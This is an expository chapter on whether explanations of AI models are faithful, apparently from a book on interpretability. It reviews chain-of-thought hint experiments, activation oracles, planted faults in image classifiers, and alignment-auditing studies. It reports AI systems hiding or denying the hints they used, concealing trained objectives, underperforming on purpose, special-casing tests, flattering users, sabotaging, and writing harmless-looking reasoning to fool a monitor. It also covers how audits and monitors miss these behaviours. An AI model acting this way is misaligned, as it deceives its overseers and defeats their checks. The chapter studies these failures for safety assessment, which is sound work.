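Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. This makes it a more promising explanation than a reason given afterwards, which cannot have influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model.

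In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues. The written reasoning never mentioned the position of the answers.

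Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to write long reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with twelve models whose weights are public. His version had four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with four possible answers and record its choice.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is A".
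3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

In Chen's test, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which a model's text not only left out a hint the model had used but denied that the question contained any.

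Young found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its score in Chen's test. This difference doesn't show that reasoning text has become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model may have changed between the tests.

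The score also depends on how the texts are marked. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge and compared it with a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Content of the hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
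| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A text can mention the professor, then work through a calculation that appears to reach the same answer independently. A reader would then know that the hint existed but not that it determined the answer.

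Longer reasoning was not consistently more faithful in Young's experiment. GPT-OSS-120B, with a median of 951 tokens, acknowledged 84.9 percent of the hints that changed its answer, while OLMo-3-7B-Think produced four times as much text and acknowledged 56.9 percent. In Chen's test, the unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones. A reader can usually get a closer match from a surrogate by accepting more detail, but the extra words in a written explanation may describe something other than what determined the answer.

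The final replies acknowledged the hints much less often than the reasoning did, so someone who reads only the replies misses most of these acknowledgements. In a rough keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to explain it, so some of the omissions may just be due to brevity.

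Planted hints are artificial, and a model might reason more faithfully without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model argues for contradictory answers, such as yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length did better but still produced unfaithful reasoning. In another of their cases, described by Barez and colleagues, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction, so anyone following the written steps would have reached a different result.

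### Does leaving out a hint make the text unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that reasoning text alone isn't enough to explain a model. They require an explanation to be sound, include steps that the answer depends on, and disclose all the relevant causes. They suspect these requirements are hard to meet because a language model processes information along many paths at once, while a text describes one step after another and so usually covers only one path.

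Zaman and Srivastava accept that the text compresses a complicated process, but argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they reproduced the hint test on three small models, at least 80 percent of the texts failed. They then applied other tests to the failures, including one that replaced the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one, so the model had been using the text in those cases.

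They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. The researchers combined the question, with or without the hint, with reasoning text from a run with or without the hint:

$$\text{direct effect}=p(\text{hint, original text})-p(\text{no hint, original text})$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=p(\text{no hint, text from hinted run})-p(\text{no hint, original text})$$

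Suppose the probability of the hinted answer starts at 10 percent. Adding the hint but keeping the original text raises it to 30 percent, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but using the text from the hinted run raises it to 45 percent, an indirect effect of 35 points. In the experiments with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically clear for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the texts didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and was not just a justification invented after the model had settled on one.

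This result answers one of the critics' charges but does not solve the practical problem. A text that argues for A without mentioning the professor names something that influenced the answer, but it leaves out why the model began arguing for A. A reader would wrongly expect the model to choose A without the professor too.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They generated many texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentions the hint. For one model this chance approached 90 percent with sixteen texts, which they take as a sign that single texts are merely incomplete. But if each text had a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for sixteen would already be

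$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%$$

and nine texts out of ten would still omit it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas hints in the question's data or formatting stayed near zero. That could equally happen if such hints have a much lower chance of a mention. At one in a thousand, sixteen texts would raise it only to 1.6 percent. The language model that judged the texts was also unreliable. When it reported a mention, it was right 36 percent of the time, and it found only 31 percent of the real mentions. The results of the other tests did not change when the researchers restricted them to texts without any words from the hint.

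### When the model needs the text

An older way to test whether an answer depends on the reasoning is to delete a step. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Lanham and colleagues, who developed this kind of test in 2023, found that answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then less in larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this pattern, found in a single family of models, holds for others. A simple alternative explanation is that a capable model can find the square root of 144 without writing anything down, so the test partly measures how easy the question is.

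If so, reasoning text should be more informative on tasks the model can't do without it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed on all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was unlikely to work. Some clues could be used without reasoning, but others required it, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

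METR then selected the clues that a model could almost never solve without writing. In 21,272 runs with these clues, it found only three where the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how to work it out. This is a looser standard than Chen's, because a text that multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, as the clue required, would pass even if the model gave a false source for the numbers. When METR checked only whether the text mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on hard clues.

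Unfaithful reasoning can still contain useful evidence. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question, reasoning and answer from another model's run, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether that model had used one. o3 detected 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no reasoning. One likely reason is that an answer to a very hard question looks suspicious when no valid derivation leads to it.

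False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 runs per thousand, and only one of them would be a real case. METR's prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more than usual. The safety argument depends on dangerous behaviour being hard enough to require written reasoning. METR thinks planning sabotage probably requires it, but a biased loan decision may need no reasoning.

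Training can also make reasoning text less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and affected its reward. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, so an assessor would have to repeat the test before relying on the results for a newer model.

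### Models that read activations

A separate model can describe what is happening inside a network, so researchers don't have to rely on what the network writes about itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Researchers insert the activations into its input where words would normally go, then add a question in English.

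The reader gets a sentence instead of a diagram with hundreds of nodes, but depends on a second model that can make its own mistakes. Researchers can measure some of these mistakes by testing the second model on hidden information that they already know. *Activation Oracles* used models that had learned information through extra training, and checked whether the second model, called an oracle, could report it from their activations when it wasn't in the input text.

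An oracle's answer may also depend on the wording of the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the two words swapped. For example, if the oracle favours "evaluation" by three points when that word comes last and by one point when it comes first, the average is two points. Averaging cancels the effect of word order, provided that the effect is equally strong both ways.

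*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too vague to check, partly because nobody had trained the oracles to express how certain they were. The paper also describes reducing invented answers by asking the same question several times and keeping an answer only if enough of the attempts agree. The oracle then leaves more questions unanswered, as the GEM program did with its boxes in 1995, and the method does not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

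*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles with further training can be unable to put particular concepts into words even when those concepts are present in the activations. An assessor who asks about deception and gets the answer "no" therefore can't tell whether the model isn't deceptive or the oracle can't report the deception. She could reduce this doubt by first testing the oracle on a model trained to deceive.

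An oracle can be right about the activations and still not explain the output. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained its oracle to answer questions about the user (37.5 percent of training), predict the surrounding text (37.5 percent), predict replies (20 percent) and predict the next step of reasoning (5 percent). All four tasks reward the oracle for information it can find in the activations or guess from them, whether or not the model used that information. To find out whether the model used it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as they do with probes.

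In May 2026, Anthropic published a method with a built-in check on its explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a list of feature strengths instead of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents readability as the new method's main advantage, because the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are themselves complex.

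A good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activation, but a person might not take the same information from them, since the two models could come to rely on odd phrasings that only they can decode. A false detail may also go unnoticed if the second model ignores it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed the findings of their audits with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with these descriptions than with the alternatives, which is evidence that the descriptions are useful even if some details are wrong.

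### How much detail a faithful text needs

A verbal explanation is easier to check when the system is a known formula. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, had one language model explain formulas in words and another reconstruct each formula from its explanation. They compared the outputs of the original and reconstructed formulas on 200 inputs. If the largest difference exceeded 2 percent of the standard deviation of the data, the first model wrote a more detailed explanation. They call this a test of faithfulness, but it measures fidelity, because it compares outputs.

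The procedure succeeded in 84 percent of 250 runs, mostly with little detail:

| What the instructions asked for | Share of successful runs that stopped here |
|---|---|
| The overall trend | 4.8% |
| Each term and whether it raises or lowers the result | 63.3% |
| The relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| Curves and interactions between terms | 11.0% |
| A full account of every term | 5.2% |

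An explanation that states only the direction of each effect doesn't normally give enough information to reconstruct a formula so closely. Many of the successful explanations at the second level presumably included the actual numbers, and may have been little more than the formula written out in words. When the reader's reconstruction was wrong, it could also get a second attempt with a note on the size of the error, which a person would not have.

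More complex formulas needed somewhat more detailed explanations, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.28), with complexity accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in the level of detail. In four of the five datasets, the level of detail varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas, so randomness in the language models hid much of any real relationship. Runs that failed at every level of detail have no minimum level to count, and leaving out these hard cases could weaken the correlation further.

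Mayrhuber and colleagues tested only formulas with 3 to 17 nodes, counting each variable, number and operation as one node. The simplest formula multiplied two variables, and the longest would fit on a single line. They used the same small language model for both roles and had no human participants. The experiment shows that researchers can search for the least detailed text that passes a test, but its results can't be used to estimate how much text a network with millions of parameters would need.

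## What a safety assessor misses at each end

A safety assessor usually has to find faults that nobody has described yet. This is harder than predicting a system's ordinary outputs, because an explanation can be right about nearly all of them and still leave out the fault.

Suppose a bank's system decides 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 100 people because they have recently moved house. A developer fits two surrogates with ten rules each. Surrogate 1 includes a rule about moving house but disagrees with the system on 1,000 other applications, so its fidelity is 99.0 percent. Surrogate 2 has a rule about something more common in its place. It disagrees with the system on all 100 wrongful refusals and 800 other applications, 900 in total, so its fidelity is 99.1 percent. If the developer picks the surrogate with the higher fidelity, the assessor will not see the fault.

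The test data may not include the features that trigger a fault. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that methods based on a dataset can only describe how a model handles the features in that dataset. When an explanation shows nothing wrong, an assessor can't tell whether the system is sound or the explanation missed something. Researchers address this by planting a fault and checking whether explanations reveal it.

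### Planted faults in image models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images in one category. A spurious cue predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85 percent of them to that category.

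Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes when an image contained them, but did poorly with the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it. The researchers scored each map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag did not indicate a fault.

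The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a model before, and some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning: normal network | No warning: faulty network | Warning: normal network | Warning: faulty network |
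|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people never clearly rejected the faulty network. Saliency maps and concepts helped somewhat by lowering its rating from 4 to 3, but a rating that lukewarm might not stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user chooses, so someone has to suspect the cue before testing for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It holds that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well they do so.

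Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tried a wider range of faults. They compared 24 abnormal image classifiers with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting points. Ten of the abnormal networks had stark faults, most of which lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 had subtle faults, such as a backdoor (a planted response to a particular trigger). A method counted as detecting a fault if its pictures for the abnormal network stood out more than those for any normal network. Another normal network would be flagged by chance about one time in 13.

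| Method | Stark faults detected (of 10) | Subtle faults detected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 |

Caricatures are generated images that show what a layer of the network responds to, and the other four methods produce saliency maps. No method detected any of the three networks whose training data lacked one of the thousand categories, although these networks misclassified every image in the missing category. Software measured the differences between pictures, so the results don't show whether a person would have noticed them.

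Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures stood out most for the images that triggered the fault. The saliency methods almost always passed this test for backdoors, but across all methods and faults, 54 percent of the scores were indistinguishable from chance.

Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in an image classifier and tested whether people could identify them. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the network label almost any picture a bullfrog, and a fork in the scene made it label the picture a cicada about 31 percent of the time. They first gave 16 saliency methods pictures that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

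They then tested nine methods that generate pictures to provoke a chosen output, which don't require an example of the trigger. A thousand people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving it a wood-grain texture.

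### Auditing exercises with language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also reports that in an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

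People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore repeated it with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the exercise by Marks and colleagues in 13 percent of attempts. The agent needed interpretability tools and a search through the training data to succeed, and it tended to stick with its first hypothesis.

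Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. If attempts failed independently, at least one of just four attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time. So the agents probably made the same mistakes, or right answers got lost among wrong ones. Anthropic also used the same exercise to develop the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

Testing on a single hidden objective can't establish which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then gave each model weaker or stronger training against confessing. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described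 the behaviour. This standard is generous, since an assessor would still have to work out which guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of these three, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
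| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue a piece of text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the start of its reply. All three are black-box tools, which work only with inputs and outputs. Steering is a white-box tool because it changes the model's activations.

The five white-box tools helped mainly on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points, a drop small enough that it could be partly chance. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on twelve models with the weaker training, which may have given the tools an advantage on such models.

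Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average but helped greatly in one case. A model expressed scepticism about regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws, and the agent normally found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs. When the agent used features about governance and regulation to guide its questions, it found the behaviour in eight. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

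In another case, relevant features didn't help. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this problem, in which a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful.

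A white-box tool may also seem useful only because it leads an auditor to ask better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by comparing each tool with a black-box method given the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When the models explained their own behaviour faithfully, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. Gradient-based attribution had an advantage only when the models' explanations were missing or misleading. Assessors should worry most about these cases, since a model that explains its faults faithfully is easy to audit.

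*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with planted biases in clinical tasks, black-box audits succeeded more often when the model stated its bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect how readily the test models disclosed their biases.

These exercises provide much more evidence about agents than about people. Three of the four human teams succeeded in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped.

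### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. During the same audit, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and found signs that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

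An assessor needs to know whether a model recognises tests, because a model that does may behave differently in use. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the descriptions mentioned this recognition on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark. It also warns that the descriptions depend on which layer of the network researchers examine, so even a repeated theme needs independent confirmation before it counts as a finding.

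Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. An outside summary of its interpretability work, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anyone reading such a list depends on the developer's labels, and labels based on example texts can be wrong, as Ameisen and colleagues found with arithmetic features.

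Nobody knows all the faults in a real model, so a developer can report what an audit found but not how much it missed. Auditing models with planted faults can partly fill this gap. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

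This is encouraging, but the saboteur models were not trained to hide what they did, and three successes is a small sample. A procedure that caught only 37 percent of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

### What simple explanations leave out

These experiments can show that particular kinds of explanation fail to reveal particular faults. The claim that brevity causes these failures rests partly on argument, because none of the experiments gave people a short and a long version of the same explanation and compared how often each revealed a planted fault.

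There is a strong argument that short explanations leave out rare exceptions. A limit on length forces some exceptions out, and a method that rewards average fidelity drops the rarest first, unless they can be described very briefly. In the nearest experimental evidence, all five methods failed to detect a missing category, a fault that affected about one image in a thousand. But the methods didn't have to fit their findings into a short explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer one would have revealed the fault.

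A list of feature weights also loses interactions between inputs because it can't represent them, as in the earlier XOR example. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* gives a hypothetical medical example in which a system combines two biomarkers with the patient's age. If LIME samples too few patients of other ages, its chart may attribute the result to the two biomarkers and miss the effect of age on them. A doctor could then wrongly apply the explanation to a much older patient.

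A fault in *AuditBench* had a similar structure. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Three of those tools read activations from the same fifty general prompts, which probably didn't bring out the behaviour. User sampling with a second model found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Even a detailed method can therefore miss an interaction if its inputs are too narrow.

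Experiments provide firmer evidence about faults that an explanation's language can't express. Saliency maps worked poorly on a blurred background, and the generated pictures did not help people recognise a change of style. A map can colour the pixels of a blurred area, but it can't show that the blur matters and the objects in the area don't.

Attention maps show how strongly a model weighs different parts of its input, but not whether a part supports the output or counts against it. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cites measurements by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which 28 to 48 percent of raw attention explanations, depending on the model and data, suggested the wrong direction of effect.

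#### False reassurance

A simple explanation can do more harm than no explanation if it makes a reader stop investigating. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a model that used race and gender to recommend whether to grant bail. Their program searched for high-fidelity explanations that left out race and gender and favoured features readers would approve of, such as previous time in jail.

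Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw the misleading explanation as when they saw its real rules. If this compares the shares of people who trusted it, at most about one in ten did so after seeing the real rules. The experiment didn't compare the misleading explanation with no explanation, so the figure measures how much concealment changed people's judgment, not how much trust an ordinary simplified explanation adds.

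The program worked because other features can stand in for race. If the other facts about defendants are enough to work out their race, an explanation can match a racially biased model on every case without mentioning race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation exists even without a perfect match, as long as

$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\le\epsilon_+$$

Here *L*(*E*, *B*), the error of the best unrestricted explanation *E*, is how often *E* disagrees with the model *B*. The restriction error ε<sub>R</sub> is how often *B* disagrees with the best substitute model that doesn't use the banned features. Keeping those features out of an explanation of the substitute adds an error, ε<sub>A</sub>. The largest error the reader will accept is ε<sub>+</sub>. The restriction error counts twice because the proof goes from the real model to the substitute and back.

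If the figures were, for example, 4, 2 and 1 percent, the left-hand side would be 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 9 percent. Someone who accepts any explanation that agrees with the model on at least 90 percent of cases could therefore accept one that hides the model's use of race. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that, apart from this threshold, readers decide by checking which features appear in the explanation, and their user study supports this.

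The explanations in the bail experiment were designed to mislead, but an honest developer could produce a similar one by accident. A program that selects explanations only for fidelity and brevity can cite another feature instead of race if that feature predicts the same decisions. How often this happens in practice is unknown and can't be determined from the bail experiment.

### What detailed explanations cost

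Detailed evidence doesn't help an assessor who doesn't read it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it marked as worrying. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw white-box outputs were too long and noisy even for their agent, so they filtered the outputs in several stages before giving them to the agent.

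Agents can also ignore available evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it, although the version with a second model was the benchmark's most successful tool. The evidence that people can do the same comes from the overload experiments described earlier, which used price formulas and decision trees rather than transcripts or circuits.

An interpretation that nobody can check may be worse than one that nobody reads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, and agents spent their time following up these false leads. This probably explains much of the drop in their success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. The researchers recognised the false confessions because they knew which behaviour they had planted. An assessor of a real model wouldn't know this, and could test a confession only by looking for the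 behaviour itself.

These experiments hardly measure delay. Anthropic says that audits take a great deal of researchers' time and may not keep up as companies release more models. Gao and colleagues took about a day per simple circuit. At that pace, one person would need about two working years for 500 circuits, assuming none was more difficult.

*How to train your model organism* builds a similar trade-off into its audits. Each request for interpretability output uses up two of the auditor's fifteen turns, so seven requests leave one turn for questioning the model. The researchers chose that number, however, and it isn't an estimate of the time and effort interpretability takes in practice. Whether delay does harm also depends on when the audit happens. Delay before release mainly postpones the system's benefits, while after release a fault can keep hurting people until someone finds it.

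Developers can save time by having an AI system read the evidence and write a summary, but the summary is also a simplified explanation. Someone must decide what to leave out, and the assessor must worry about the system writing the summary as well as the one being assessed. Petri, for example, ran 106 test scenarios on each model, kept the 50 transcripts it scored as most important, and offered the agent both summaries and full texts of them.

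With Petri, the agent found a tendency to give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But it found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without. In runs where it read the summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

Agents sometimes missed the answer even when the summary contained it. One model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery. These results are evidence that summaries can narrow an investigation, but weaker evidence against summaries in general, because Petri's standard scenarios mostly involved high-stakes sabotage and its developers hadn't designed them to find behaviours like these.

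### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger usually creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output, so real faults may be much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their models, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of a network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

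The method of planting behaviours in test models matters. In *AuditBench*, averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2 percent on models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a developer could more than double a tool's apparent success by choosing the easier kind of test model.

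Denain and Steinhardt reply that an easy test is still informative when a method fails it. Their normal networks were nearly identical, which should have made an abnormal one stand out, and they created half of their backdoors by altering 30 to 50 percent of the training data. A method that misses a fault under these conditions is unlikely to find a subtler one in a real system, though passing the test proves little.

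This reply works only if the planted fault is easier to find than a natural one. That is plausible for the image models, but less plausible for language models that researchers have trained not to disclose the fault. A model with a natural fault, such as reliance on a watermark, hasn't been trained to hide it, so a tool that fails on the hardest *AuditBench* models might still find it. Casper and colleagues are also more cautious than Denain and Steinhardt, and say it isn't clear how strongly failure on their test counts against a tool.

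In audits of Claude 4 models, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several natural behaviours, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These findings show that such tools can discover natural behaviours, but they don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many others the agent missed.

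## Choosing an explanation for a safety assessment

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) guides developers in choosing an explanation by its purpose. For checking whether a system is fair or robust, it puts fidelity first and recommends explanations that let the reader work out the output, such as a decision tree. For justifying a decision to a patient or colleague, it puts ease of understanding first and suggests feature weights or similar cases.

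A safety assessor also has to decide how much error she can accept. She can do this in five steps:

1. State the safety question. "Can the machine start while A is no?" is specific enough for an explanation to answer, but "Is the machine safe?" isn't.
2. Decide which inputs count. These may be the operating distribution, the operating distribution plus likely faults, or every possible input if someone might attack the system.
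3. Estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how often she could tolerate one.
4. Find out who will read the explanation and how much time they have.
5. Choose the simplest explanation whose error is tolerable for that question.

The assessor can rule out some explanations before measuring their error. If she needs to know whether two inputs interact, a list of feature weights can't show this, however long it is. Sometimes no readable explanation passes, and she has to test the system directly, restrict its inputs or reject it. Markus and colleagues point out that developers can test for properties such as fairness and stability without any explanation. They add that an explanation may not be worth producing when a system has little impact or has already been shown to work well.

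### Two questions about the guard program

Suppose a manufacturer's guard programs make ten million decisions a year, which is about 137 machines each used 200 times a day. If B to G are all yes once in a million uses, the explanation "It depends on A" is wrong for about ten decisions a year. If A is no in half of those cases, a machine starts unexpectedly about five times a year.

The assessor can turn this into an estimate of harm:

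$$\text{harm per year}=N\times p\times h$$

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *p* is the share that the explanation gets dangerously wrong, and *h* is the average harm each time. If one unexpected start in fifty injures someone who trusted the rule and reached into the machine, the result is

$$10{,}000{,}000\times 0.0000005\times 0.02=0.1$$

injuries a year, or one every ten years. If the manufacturer's limit is one in a hundred years, the short rule fails by a factor of ten.

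The clause "but if B to G are all yes, the answer is reversed" takes a few seconds to read. Even a newly defined concept added only about six seconds in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. The assessor should accept the longer sentence because she can learn from it what to ask the manufacturer to fix, even though it doesn't stop the machine from starting.

Unlike the assessor, an operator whose machine won't start wants to know what to change, and he can learn that from the explanation "A is no". If B to G aren't all yes, which he can check in the machine's log, setting A to yes will start it. The short rule gives the wrong reason only when A is already yes and the exception applies, which happens about five times a year across all the machines. He would then see that A is yes, realise that the reason must be wrong and call an engineer. The assessor can't rely on noticing her error so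 easily, because the first sign of it might be an injury.

### Layered explanations

A layered explanation can serve both readers by starting with a short account and linking it to more detailed ones that the reader can check. For the guard program, the top layer could be "It depends on A, except about once in a million uses, when the machine may start while A is no." The next layer would give the exact condition, and the bottom layer would give the results of testing all 1,024 inputs.

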